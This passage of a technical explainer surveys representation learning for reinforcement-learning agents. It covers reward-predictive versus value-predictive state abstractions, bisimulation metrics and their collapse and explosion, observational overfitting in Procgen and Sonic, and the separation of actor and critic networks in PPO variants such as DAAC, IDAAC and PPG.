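for every state $s$, every number of steps $t$ and every sequence of actions. Someone who knows only the vector $\phi(s)$ and the planned actions can predict the rewards without looking at the original state. The condition does not mention a policy, so it covers actions that a trained agent would never take.

In an environment without randomness, if every sequence of actions gives the same rewards from two states, then the states have the same optimal return for each first action, and so the same best actions. States with the same best actions can still differ in value, as with the 2-point and 1-point parcels, which have the same best route.

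PPO requires less of the agent's representation vector than reward prediction does. Its critic learns to predict only the current policy's return, and neither the critic's loss nor the clipped objective requires the vector to encode what would happen after action sequences the policy doesn't take.

A representation that preserves the values of a poor policy can even rule out a good policy in the same environment. Lehnert and Littman give an example with two states, A and B, and two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the agent picks actions at random, each action has the same expected return in A as in B, so a value-predictive representation may merge the two states. But the best first action is $a$ in A and $b$ in B. Some action sequences also bring different rewards from the two states. For example, $b, a, a$ brings rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 from A, and of 0, 1 and 1 from B.

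A PPO policy is close to random early in training, so it could form a merger like this one. The merger might not last, because once the policy had learned to repeat $a$ after reaching the higher-reward state, the returns from A and B would differ, and the critic's loss would push their vectors apart.

### A grid where the reward moves

*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2021) illustrates the difference on a 3×3 grid. The agent starts on a random tile and can move up, down, left or right. In environment A, reaching the right-hand column gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

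Moving right is optimal on every tile, so a reward-maximising representation can merge all nine tiles into one state. A reward-predictive representation has to track how far away the reward is. The reward is one step from the middle column and two from the left column, regardless of row, so the tiles form three groups, one for each column.

In environment B, the agent is rewarded for reaching the middle column instead. It should still move right from the left column, but it should now move left from the right column. With the three column groups, it can learn to step left in the right column and keep its old behaviour in the left one. With a single merged state, it has to use the same action probabilities on every tile. If it always moves right, it never leaves the right column. Its best option is to choose left and right with equal probability, which takes two steps on average instead of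 one (assuming that a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is).

Grouping states by column can also fail. If the middle row gave the reward instead, the agent would need to know whether it was above or below that row, and it cannot work this out from its column. If the top row gave the reward, moving up would be optimal everywhere, so even the single merged state would be enough once the agent had learned the new action. Whether merging states does harm depends on the best actions in the new environment.

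Hlynsson and Wiskott also built a representation from reward predictions. They collected episodes with a random policy, trained a network to predict the discounted final reward, and used one of its hidden layers to preprocess images for other agents. They report that this representation, and extra rewards derived from the same predictor, significantly improved PPO and another actor-critic method in visual environments with a single goal.

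Their training target is less demanding than the reward-predictive condition, which requires a prediction for every sequence of actions. For a state $m$ steps before the end of an episode, the target is $\gamma^m$ times the final reward, which is a single sample of the random controller's return. By the definitions in the table, the layer preserves value under the random controller. This difference doesn't show up in the 3×3 grid because each column is at a different distance from the reward. In a larger grid, tiles that are far apart can be equally far from the goal.

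### Which abstractions transfer

Lehnert and Littman tested this on two 100-cell grids that differed in their rewards and in how the agent could move between cells. They compressed the first grid into 50 groups in two ways. The reward-predictive version merged directly connected cells, which roughly preserved the agent's location. The value-predictive version merged cells with similar optimal returns, so it grouped the corners at opposite ends of one side of the grid.

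Either representation was enough to solve the first task. The second task required different actions in the two corners. The agent with the reward-predictive representation reached the goal quickly, but the agent with the value-predictive one did not reach it within 5,000 steps.

Lehnert and Littman then repeated the test with representations learned from data. They kept each one fixed and used it to learn the second task from data sets of various sizes, drawing 20 data sets of each size. The reward-predictive representation often led to a near-optimal policy with little data, and needed less data than a method that built a table of every transition. The value-predictive one failed almost every time. In these experiments the representation had to compress 100 cells into 50 groups or 50 dimensions, so it had to lose some information. A large network doesn't have to merge states in this way.

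A second experiment shows where reward prediction stops helping. A lock has three dials, each with the digits 0 to 4, and each of three actions turns one dial. In training, the right dial is broken and spins at random, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when the left and middle dials both show 4. The right dial's position doesn't help predict reward, so a reward-predictive representation can reduce the 125 combinations to 25. Lehnert and Littman then reused the representations from training in two changed locks, where a Q-learning agent built on them to learn each lock from scratch.

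| Change from the training lock | Value-predictive representation | Reward-predictive representation |
|---|---|---|
| New combination on the left and middle dials; left dial turns the other way | Slower than with no abstraction | Almost as fast as a hand-made abstraction that ignores the right dial |
| New combination on the left and right dials; left dial turns the other way; middle dial spins at random | Slower than with no abstraction | Slower than with no abstraction |

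In the first changed lock, the reward and the dynamics differ from training, but the same two dials still matter. In the second, the right dial now matters, but the representation has discarded it. A reward-predictive representation can therefore still work with new rewards, new dynamics and a new optimal policy, as long as states that were equivalent in training remain equivalent. A value-predictive representation depends on the values of one policy, so it works reliably only if the optimal behaviour in the new task is roughly the same.

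The right dial, like the colour of the warehouse floor, became relevant to reward only after the environment changed. In the old warehouse, yellow and grey tiles brought identical rewards after every sequence of actions, so learning to predict reward sequences would not have made the agent retain floor colour either. It would have helped if the change had been in which parcels earn reward, as long as the parcels already differed in value during training.

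*Reward-Predictive Clustering* (Lehnert, Frank and Littman, 2022) extended the idea to deep networks. Its algorithm starts with every observation in one group. It trains a network to predict the immediate reward of each action and splits the group where the predictions differ. It then splits the groups again by their *successor features*, which here summarise how often the agent will later visit each existing group, and repeats this step until the groups stop changing. In a 4×4 grid where the right-hand column gives reward, the splits spread out from that column until each column is its own group.

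They tested the algorithm on a lock with ten digits per dial, shown as images of handwritten digits. The right dial was again broken. The algorithm found 100 groups, one for each pair of left and middle digits, after setting aside less than 0.5% of the data as spurious groups. They then froze the resulting network and let a DQN agent train only one linear layer on top of it in three changed locks. They compared this agent with a DQN agent that started from random weights and with one that had first learned the training lock, using 20 random seeds for each agent and lock.

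The agent with the frozen representation beat the other two in all three locks. The agent that started from the weights learned on the training lock did worse than the one that started from random weights, because it first repeated its old behaviour and then had to unlearn it. In two of the locks, the left and middle digits still mattered, so the frozen representation was expected to help. In the third, the left dial was broken and the reward depended on the middle and right dials, but the frozen representation helped even more.

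Lehnert and colleagues attribute this result to the policy the agent found. The agent turned the middle dial to 9, which the representation still showed, and then kept turning the right dial until it received the reward, so it never needed to read the right digit. The representation could no longer predict rewards, but it could still support a good policy. They note that other tasks would not allow this shortcut.

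The same shortcut existed in the second changed lock of the earlier experiment. Every episode started with the left dial already correct, so turning the right dial repeatedly would have opened the lock. The merged states apparently made this policy slower to learn, but not impossible. The two experiments used different learners and different numbers of digits, so they can't show why the outcomes differed.

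Learned reward-predictive representations also contain errors, which add up over a sequence. Lehnert and Littman's bound on the error in predicting the reward at step $T$ depends on the one-step errors and the size $M$ of the learned transition matrices. It grows in proportion to $T$ if $M$ is 1, and can grow exponentially if $M$ is larger. In the handwritten lock, misreading the first image of a 1,000-step sequence made all the later predictions wrong. The clustering algorithm also needs the whole data set at once, and a way to run it while an agent is still collecting experience, as a PPO agent does, has not yet been worked out.

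### Measuring how different two states are

The clustering algorithm's splits start from differences in reward. *Bisimulation*, an older notion of equivalence between states, rests on the same principle. *Transfer with Model Features in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2018) defines two states as *bisimilar* if every action gives the same immediate reward in both states and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states.

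Bisimulation can be stricter than reward prediction when transitions are random. In an example from Lehnert and Littman's 2019 paper, state A always leads to a state that gives a reward of 0.5 on every step, while state B is equally likely to lead to a state that gives 1 or a state that gives 0. The expected rewards are the same, so a reward-predictive representation can merge A and B, but the two states are not bisimilar because their transition probabilities differ.

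Exact equivalence is brittle. If one state pays 1 and another pays 1.001, they are not bisimilar, however alike they are otherwise. A *bisimulation metric* replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance. The original version takes the largest difference over all actions, which is hard to compute when there are many of them. The *on-policy* version compares only what happens under the current policy $\pi$. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, state it as

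$$d_\pi(s_i, s_j) = |r_i^\pi - r_j^\pi| + \gamma\, W_1(d_\pi)\big(\mathcal{P}^\pi(\cdot \mid s_i),\, \mathcal{P}^\pi(\cdot \mid s_j)\big)$$

Here $r_i^\pi$ is the expected immediate reward in state $s_i$, and $\mathcal{P}^\pi(\cdot \mid s_i)$ is the distribution of next states. $W_1$ is the *Wasserstein distance* between the two next-state distributions. It is the smallest average distance, measured by $d_\pi$, that any pairing of the possible successors of $s_i$ with those of $s_j$ can give. This makes the definition recursive. Two states are close if they give about the same immediate reward and lead to states that are close.

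If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, each state has a single successor and the recursion unrolls into a sum:

$$d_\pi(s_i, s_j) = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, |r_{i,k} - r_{j,k}|$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the reward $k$ steps after $s_i$. The difference in value between the two states is the same sum without the absolute-value signs, so it can never be larger than the distance. The metric can be much larger than the difference in value, however. With $\gamma = 0.99$, suppose a reward of 1 arrives after 100 steps from one state and after 101 steps from the other. Their values differ by only 0.004, but their distance is 0.73, because neither reward has a partner at the same step.

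A feature that affects reward only after a long delay adds little to the sum. If one state leads to a reward of 1 after 100 steps and the other never does, the distance between them at $\gamma = 0.99$ is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, whereas distances can be as large as 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance between the same two states is about 0.00003.

The distance between two states also depends on the policy. In the example of the lamp that shows which of two gates is open, suppose the two routes are mirror images and the robot picks a gate at random. From either lamp state, it reaches the open gate half the time. The Wasserstein term pairs successes with successes and failures with failures, so the distance between the two lamp states is zero. A representation that followed the metric exactly would merge them at the junction where the robot has to choose,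 and no policy using that representation could learn to pick the open gate reliably. The original metric would keep them apart because going left has different consequences in the two states.

### Collapse and explosion

Zhang and colleagues developed *Deep Bisimulation for Control* (DBC) to use the bisimulation metric in a deep network. DBC trains the encoder so that the distance between two images' vectors matches the metric, using a learned model to predict the next vectors. This is meant to filter out distractions. If two images differ only in the background, their rewards and next states are alike, so the loss pulls their vectors together.

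This pull becomes harmful if the agent has not yet met a reward. All the reward differences are then zero, so a distance of zero between every pair of states satisfies the definition, and it is the only solution. The encoder can satisfy the loss perfectly by mapping every observation to the same vector. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove the general version, in which the largest distance between any two states obeys

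$$\max_{i,j} d_\pi(s_i, s_j) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \max_{i,j} |r_i^\pi - r_j^\pi|$$

They also prove that, with deterministic transitions, the average distance equals the average reward difference multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. The average distance therefore shrinks as rewards become rarer, even before it reaches zero. During training on a pole-balancing task, the measured ratio of average distance to average reward difference settled at the predicted value.

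Collapse can sustain itself because the policy reads its observations through the encoder. Once different states have the same vector, the policy can't act differently in them, so it becomes less likely to find the reward that would separate them. Zhang and colleagues proved that the representation and the policy converge together, but their proof assumed a policy that keeps improving. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong argue that a collapsed representation can break this assumption.

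The reward-predictive clustering algorithm would have the same problem. Given a data set with no rewards, it would find nothing to split and stop with a single group. An agent trained only on reward is less prone to this. Without rewards, its encoder gets no useful training signal, but no loss pulls the representations of different states together, and the random starting weights already preserve many distinctions.

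The opposite failure is *explosion*, in which errors in the learned model push the vectors further and further apart. Suppose two states have equal rewards, and the model predicts next vectors 5% further apart than the current ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target distance is about 1.04 times the current one. If the encoder fits the target and the model keeps stretching the distance by 5%, 100 rounds multiply it by almost 50. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that a unique, bounded metric exists if the model's predictions stay within the set of valid representations. They found that DBC's vectors exploded on the pole-balancing task with sparse reward.

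They propose three changes to DBC:

- *A limit on the length of the vectors.* The encoder and the model project any vector that is too long back onto a ball whose diameter is the largest distance that the theory allows. This prevents explosion.
- *An intrinsic reward.* The agent earns a bonus when the model predicts the next vector badly. The bonus encourages exploration and makes rewards differ between states, which works against collapse.
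- *Inverse dynamics.* An extra network has to predict the action from two successive vectors, so the encoder has to keep whatever the agent's actions change.

An inverse dynamics objective would not make the agent keep information about the lamp, because the robot has no influence on it. The intrinsic reward might, but only while the model still makes errors that depend on the lamp.

The experiments compare these changes with the original DBC and with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and has no bisimulation loss. In the first task, the agent had to balance a pole but earned reward only within 1% of the usual range of angles. SAC solved it and DBC struggled. When the researchers added random numbers to the observation as distractors, SAC failed too, but the version with the length limit and intrinsic rewards still solved the task.

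In the second task, a car had to climb out of a valley and received a reward only at the end. Every method without an intrinsic reward stayed near zero. Adding the intrinsic reward to DBC was not enough, because learning remained unstable without the length limit. With both, the agent succeeded, and adding inverse dynamics made learning faster and steadier.

The researchers also tested their method on two simulated control tasks with image inputs, one of them with sparse reward, using five random seeds. It clearly beat DBC in every condition. It performed about as well as SAC without distractions, and learned somewhat faster than SAC with natural videos in the background. DBC made no progress when the reward was sparse and the background was moving. So the repairs mostly recovered the performance lost by using the metric.

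Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also tried a smaller discount in the metric than in the return, and report surprisingly strong results. A smaller discount reduces the effect of model errors, which build up over long horizons, but it makes features with delayed effects on reward even harder to detect. At a discount of 0.5, a reward 100 steps away adds practically nothing to the distance. The two researchers also warn that removing information that seems unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent has not seen.

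### Predicted rewards in place of real ones

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, address collapse by changing how the metric is defined. Their method, TEB, trains a network to predict the reward as a normal distribution. The metric then uses the difference between two samples from these predictions instead of the difference between the real rewards.

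The standard deviation of each prediction has a minimum above zero, so two samples almost always differ. If both predictions have the same mean and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected absolute difference is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13\sigma$. Liang and colleagues prove that the expected largest distance among the states without reward therefore stays above zero.

The proof guarantees a gap between vectors but doesn't identify which states should be separated. If $\sigma$ were the same everywhere, the noise would add as much distance between two images with different backgrounds as between images of a closed gate and an open one. Useful distinctions have to come from the predicted means. Liang and colleagues train the predictor on the discounted sum of the next several rewards, so once the agent has found a reward, the states leading up to it also get different predictions.

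TEB also uses the metric for exploration. It measures how far a state is from an average of the states in the training batch, and gives the agent a bonus for moving to states further from that average. The bonus is the discounted distance after the step minus the distance before it. Rewards of this form, called *potential-based*, do not change the optimal policy.

Liang and colleagues tested TEB on six simulated robotic manipulation tasks with image input and sparse reward, building on DrQ-v2, an actor-critic method for images. TEB learned faster and reached higher success rates than every baseline, including an earlier method based on bisimulation. Its best success rates were 87.9% at pulling an object with a stick and 98.4% at pushing an object back. Each result comes from only three random seeds. The agents trained and tested on the same tasks, so the results show how well TEB learns under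 sparse reward but not how well its representation would work in a changed environment.

In a further comparison without the exploration bonus, the metric did better with predicted rewards than with real ones on most of the three tasks tested. Predicted rewards differ from real ones in both their noise and their multi-step target, so the comparison does not show which difference helped.

The bonus also worked in mazes with no reward. After 100,000 steps, TEB had visited 87% of one square maze, while the best of ten other exploration methods had visited 71%. In the hardest maze, which has a bottleneck, TEB had visited 47% and the best other method 46%. The agent received its state directly instead of through images, so TEB did not train an encoder and these results reflect only the bonus.

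Neither Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong nor Liang and colleagues built their method on PPO, but other researchers have combined PPO agents with MICo, a related distance that relies on sampled states.

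## When ignoring detail helps: features specific to the training levels

The robot that slid on the yellow tiles had ignored a feature it later needed, but an agent can also fail by using a feature it should have ignored. Suppose the robot trains in five warehouses, each with walls of a different colour, and only the blue one has its bay on the left. The robot can earn full return by turning left only where the walls are blue. It will then fail in a sixth warehouse that has blue walls and a bay on the right.

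Wall colour is unrelated to the bay's position across all the warehouses the generator could produce, so PPO's updates would give it no lasting influence on the policy if the agent trained on the full range. In a training set of five warehouses, wall colour can match the bay's position by chance. It is then a proxy cue within the training levels, although it is still an always irrelevant feature.

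Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) call this failure *observational overfitting* in their paper *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. Overfitting means learning patterns that hold in the training data but not outside it. Here those patterns are in what the agent sees, while the rules of the environment stay the same.

They trained agents to play the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog on 47 levels, with reward for moving right, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer, scoreboard, clouds and background textures. The timer advances as the agent moves through the level, and the background scrolls backwards as the character moves forwards, so both track progress. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

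When Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gain is probably real. It is only about 10%, though, and the agent could still use the clouds and textures.

### A second copy of the state

To study the problem without the complications of a real game, Song and colleagues built observations from two parts:

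$$o = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the true state and $\theta$ identifies the level. The function $f$ produces features that mean the same thing in every level, such as enemy positions, while $g_\theta$ produces features whose meaning depends on the level, such as a background that scrolls with progress. The function $h$ combines the two into one observation. Dynamics and reward are the same in every level, so any drop in performance on new levels must come from the observations.

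Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that each level shows the agent a different part of one environment, because the same rules apply throughout a game. They therefore object to describing the levels as a distribution of different environments. On their account, playing well on a new level means generalising to new states, much as a classifier generalises to new images. They treat good performance across environments with different rules as a separate and much harder problem. On this view, an agent that has stopped relying on wall colour is no closer to handling slippery tiles.

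The simplest version of the construction is a linear control problem. The agent has to push a state towards zero at low cost, and its policy is a single matrix that multiplies the observation. By default, the observation has 100 numbers from $f$ and 1,000 from $g_\theta$, and each group contains the full state, scrambled differently. The best policy across all levels uses only the first group. In a single training level, however, the agent can read the state from either group or any mixture of the two, with the same cost.

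A one-dimensional version shows which mixture gradient descent finds. The action $a$ is added to the state $s$, and the agent is trained to minimize $\frac{1}{2}(s+a)^2$, so the best action is $-s$. The agent sees $s$ and also $cs$, where $c$ is +1 in some levels and −1 in others, and its policy is $a = k_1 s + k_2 cs$. If it trains on one level with $c = +1$, the two inputs are identical, so both weights get the same gradient and move from 0 to −0.5, which brings the training objective to zero. In a level with $c = -1$, the action is $-0.5s + 0.5s = 0$, so the agent does nothing.

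Adding a training level with $c = -1$ solves the problem. The gradients on $k_2$ from the two levels cancel, and training ends with $k_1 = -1$ and $k_2 = 0$.

With many numbers instead of one, a new level rarely cancels the useful part of the action so exactly, but the error remains. Song and colleagues prove for a one-step problem that gradient descent from random starting weights always leaves a generalisation gap. In experiments on the full problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. Replacing the policy matrix with a product of several matrices made the gap smaller. The product can express only policies that the single matrix could also express, so the improvement must come from the path gradient descent takes.

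They found similar effects when they trained neural networks with PPO on standard control tasks with ten training levels each. Test performance rose substantially during training on some tasks, such as pole balancing, but not on others. Wider and deeper networks often generalised better.

Surprisingly, larger networks memorised fewer levels in one test. Song and colleagues showed three image networks only the level-specific part of the observation, so the agent could succeed only by memorising how each level encoded the state. The smallest network, with about 600,000 parameters, memorised 30 levels but not 50. The next, with 622,000, memorised 2 but not 5, and the largest, with 823,000, could not memorise even 2. On CoinRun, the network that memorised least also performed best of the three on new levels.

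Network design does not, however, remove the problem. Song and colleagues also trained 16 larger architectures on 100 levels of CoinRun, where the highest possible score is 10. All 16 scored 9 or 10 on the training levels, but between 2.5 and 6.5 on new ones.

### Predicting return takes more detail than choosing actions

An agent that shares one encoder between actor and critic has another reason to use decorative features. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates this with two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game. Both levels start with the same arrangement of platform, bombs and character, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The best action is the same in both, because the goal is always to the right.

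A PPO agent finished the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. The only reward is 10 at the goal, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the opening value differs between the levels, at about 9.76 in the black one and 9.51 in the blue one. The agent sees only part of the level at a time, and the opening screen doesn't show how far away the goal is. The critic can therefore reduce its loss only by recognising the level, for instance by learning that black backgrounds go with higher returns. If the actor uses the same encoder, its representation then contains background features that are irrelevant to the right action.

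A difference of 0.25 on a return of about 10 is small. But levels also vary in difficulty, so telling them apart helps the critic more than their lengths alone suggest. A level where the agent often dies under the current policy has a much lower value than one it always finishes.

Raileanu and Fergus tested the argument by training PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels of each Procgen game. In most games, both test scores and the critic's loss rose with the number of training levels, so the agents that generalised better had critics that predicted return less accurately. In a single environment, a more accurate critic usually goes with better performance, because it makes the actor's updates less noisy.

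The correlation alone does not show that accurate value prediction causes poor generalisation. Training on more levels raises the critic's loss because more levels are harder to memorise. It also breaks accidental links between decoration and the right action, which would help the actor generalise even if the critic had no effect on it.

Two more measurements support the claim that critics trained on few levels memorise them. In several games, an agent trained on 200 levels predicted a value that rose almost linearly during an episode, as it would if the network could tell how many steps were left. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. Raileanu and Fergus also recorded the predicted values for the opening screens of 200 levels in three games. These predictions generally varied less between levels for agents trained on more levels, although all the agents had trained on those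 200.

### Separate networks: DAAC and IDAAC

Giving the actor and critic separate networks stops the critic's loss from shaping the actor's representation, but it can also make the actor learn worse. The policy gradient is noisy, especially with image inputs, and the critic's loss gives a shared encoder a steadier training signal. Raileanu and Fergus cite an experiment from the paper that introduced *phasic policy gradient* (PPG), a variant of PPO, in which an agent with fully separate networks learned far worse than one with a shared network and made no progress in many games.

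Raileanu and Fergus replaced that signal with one that depends less on the level. In their method, *decoupled advantage actor-critic* (DAAC), the policy network also learns to predict the advantage of the chosen action:

$$J_{\text{DAAC}} = J_\pi + \alpha_s S_\pi - \alpha_a L_A$$

The first two terms are PPO's clipped objective and entropy bonus. The third, $L_A$, is the squared error of the predicted advantage. The advantage targets are calculated from the predictions of a separate value network.

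The two Ninja levels show why the advantage is a better target. If the agent stands still for one step, it reaches the goal one step later, so under the best policy the advantage of standing still is $(\gamma - 1)V$. That is about −0.0098 in the black level and −0.0095 in the blue one. The values differ by 0.25, but the advantages differ by only 0.0003, so recognising the background barely helps the network predict the advantage.

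The second method, *invariant* DAAC (IDAAC), adds a small adversarial network that predicts which of two observations from the same episode came first, based on their representations. The encoder is trained to keep these predictions uncertain, which discourages the representation from carrying information about how much of the level remains.

Raileanu and Fergus trained all methods on 200 levels of each game and averaged the results over 10 seeds. The scores below are relative to PPO, which scores 100 on each set of levels.

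| Method | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

The standard deviations are about 6, so the extra gain from the adversary is within the noise. PPG did better than the other two on the training levels and worse on the test levels. Results differ a great deal between games, as these returns on training and test levels show.

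| Game | PPO (training / test) | PPG (training / test) | IDAAC (training / test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 / 3.7 | 19.9 / 11.2 | 21.8 / 18.5 |
| Climber | 6.9 / 5.6 | 10.2 / 2.8 | 10.2 / 8.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 / 24.9 | 49.6 / 47.2 | 38.6 / 37.0 |
| Maze | 9.1 / 5.5 | 9.0 / 5.1 | 6.4 / 5.6 |

In Climber, PPG and IDAAC earned the same return in training, but on new levels PPG's return fell by 7.4 points and IDAAC's by 1.9. In StarPilot, PPG scored much higher than IDAAC on both the training levels and new ones. In Maze, the gap between training and test returns was 0.8 for IDAAC and 3.6 for PPO, but IDAAC's gap was smaller only because it did worse on the training levels, and their test scores were almost the same.

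Two altered versions of DAAC help to explain the average gain. In one, the separate policy network predicted the value instead of the advantage. In the other, a single shared network predicted both the value and the advantage. DAAC matched or beat both versions in most games, on training and test levels. The benefit therefore doesn't come only from a more accurate critic or from preventing interference between the two objectives. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

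Raileanu and Fergus also tested how much each agent depended on the background. They took 1,000 observations from training levels of three games, made 10 copies of each with different backgrounds, and measured how much each agent's representation changed. It changed less in DAAC and IDAAC than in PPO and PPG trained on the same 200 levels. The action probabilities, however, showed no significant difference between methods. Some buttons in these games do the same thing, so probabilities can shift between them without changing behaviour, and Raileanu and Fergus call this part of the test inconclusive. DAAC and IDAAC encoded the background less strongly, but the test did not establish that they used it less.

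### How much separation is enough

*Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Nafi, Ali and Hsu) compared four degrees of separation between the actor and critic on Procgen. The encoder had 15 convolutional layers to process the image, and the actor and critic shared all 15, the first 10, the first 5 or none.

Separation is not the only thing that matters, since sharing 5 layers worked worse than sharing 10. Sharing the first 10 layers gave the best results on three of the four aggregate measures that Nafi and colleagues used, and full separation was slightly ahead on the fourth, the mean. They argue that early layers detect edges and parts of objects, which both the actor and the critic need, and that a policy branch with many layers of its own gets too little help from the critic's gradient. A run with 10 shared layers also took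 3 to 5 GPU hours, compared with 5 to 10 for fully separate networks.

The exception was Plunder, a game in which the episode ends when an on-screen countdown bar runs out. Remaining time predicts return very well, but the agent mostly needs to look at the ships to aim. Only the fully separate networks learned to play well. Heat maps showed that the partially separated agent's policy focused on the whole bar, and Nafi and colleagues suggest that the critic's influence on the shared layers caused this. They recommend full separation when the screen contains an obvious cue for value, and partial separation otherwise.

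### What the actor and critic each keep

Returns on new levels don't show which features an agent's representation has dropped. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, by Samuel Garcin, Trevor McInroe and colleagues, measures this with *mutual information*. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. In units called nats, learning the outcome of a fair coin toss gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ of information.

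Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, then estimated four quantities from 4,096 steps taken by each trained agent. In the table, $Z$ is the representation vector, $Z'$ is the next one, $L$ is the identity of the level, $V$ is the return that followed and $A$ is the action. The percentages show the change when PPO's actor and critic had separate networks instead of a shared one.

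| Measure | What a high value means | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | The vector reveals which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | The vector reveals how much return will follow | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | Two successive vectors reveal the action taken between them | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | One vector helps to identify the next | −96% | +324% |

The first row is consistent with the Ninja argument. Once the critic had its own network, it encoded more information about which level it was in, and the actor encoded less. The two diverged most in the last row, where the critic's vectors became much more predictable from one step to the next and the actor's kept almost no information about the sequence.

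The actor's information about value rose 37% even though the critic's loss no longer reached its encoder. Garcin and colleagues traced this gain to the critic's effect on the actor's updates through the advantages, which led the policy to collect observations that contained more information about value. The actor retained about the same share of the available value information, 89% with a shared encoder and 90% with its own. The share of available level information that it retained fell from 65% to 52%.

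Of the three methods tested, only PPO showed that drop. In PPG, the share of level information in the actor's representation rose from 70% to 75.5% when the networks were separated, and in a close variant of PPG it barely changed. Separating the networks therefore doesn't always make the actor discard more level information.

The training schedule also changed with the architecture. The shared PPO network made three passes over each batch, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic nine, which may account for some of the differences in the table. Garcin and colleagues ruled out network size as the reason for the separate networks' better returns, because these networks beat a shared network with four times as many parameters.

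Even without advantage prediction, their separate PPO networks also outperformed the shared version, which conflicts with the failures reported in the PPG paper. In most of their tests, adding an advantage-prediction objective to the actor made no noticeable difference. The experiments did not isolate which setting caused the disagreement.

### An inspector who needs two categories

Garcin and colleagues explain the pattern with an invented assembly line. The agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. It gets a higher reward for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. Levels differ in their specifications and in the number and order of parts. The agent sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part under inspection.

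An ideal representation can be defined as one that allows the lowest possible loss with as few distinct vectors as possible. The actor needs only two vectors, one shared by all situations where it should accept the part and one shared by all situations where it should reject it. The representation leaves out the shape of the part, the specifications and the length of the line, because once the encoder has compared the part with the specification, the agent can decide correctly without them.

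The ideal critic must distinguish situations by how much return is left. If each correct decision earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the value for a perfect inspector is 2.97 with three parts left to inspect and 9.56 with ten. Some values occur only in levels with long lines, so a vector that encodes the value also contains some information about the level.

Neither representation can replace the other, because the actor's two vectors do not encode how many parts remain and the critic's vectors do not encode whether the current part is defective. An agent with only the critic's vectors could do no better than reject every part to keep the episode going. A shared encoder has to keep both kinds of information, and if its capacity is limited, the critic's features can crowd out the ones the actor needs.

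An overfitted actor would instead keep details that identify the training level. It might learn that a line with three parts always means level 1, where it should reject the triangle. This earns full return on the training levels but fails on a new level with three parts and a good triangle.

Even the ideal actor's vector contains some information about the level. Suppose two levels are equally common, one with 10% defective parts and the other with 50%. If the vector encodes "reject", the agent is more likely to be in the second level. The mutual information between the vector and the level is about 0.10 nats, compared with 0.69 for full knowledge of the level. Removing this information would make some decisions wrong.

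### How level information limits the generalisation gap

Garcin and colleagues connect the actor's level information to the generalisation gap with an inequality, which builds on a result by Bertrán and colleagues (2020):

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A; L)}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $Z_A$ is the actor's representation, and $D$ is a constant chosen so that every state's value lies between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. In a game where returns lie between −10 and 10, $D$ is 20. With 200 training levels and 1 nat of level information, the bound is $\sqrt{(800/200) \times 1} = 2$ points of return.

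| Training levels | Level information in the actor | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 nats | 0.63 |
| 200 | 1 nat | 2.00 |
| 200 | 5.3 nats (identifies the level exactly) | 4.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 nat | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 nats (identifies the level exactly) | 0.86 |

The number of training levels affects the bound more than the actor's information about them does. An actor that recognises all 10,000 of its training levels has a tighter bound than one with 1 nat of information about which of 200 levels it is in. The bound scales with the square root of this information, so a 20% reduction, the size of the change in PPO's actor, lowers the bound by only about 11%.

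A low bound doesn't guarantee a good return. An agent whose encoder maps every observation to the same vector keeps no information about the level, but it plays badly on every level. The bound also applies only to new levels from the same generator, so it doesn't cover changes such as yellow tiles becoming slippery.

### Does value information help or harm the actor?

PPG trains the actor to predict value, although the argument from Ninja is a reason to keep value information away from the actor. It alternates between two phases. In the settings that Garcin and colleagues used, the first phase consists of 32 rounds of ordinary policy updates. The second phase pools the data from all 32 rounds, more than 500,000 decisions, and uses it to train the critic further and to make the actor's encoder predict value too, which is called *value distillation*. During this second phase, a penalty on changes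 to the action probabilities keeps the policy from changing much.

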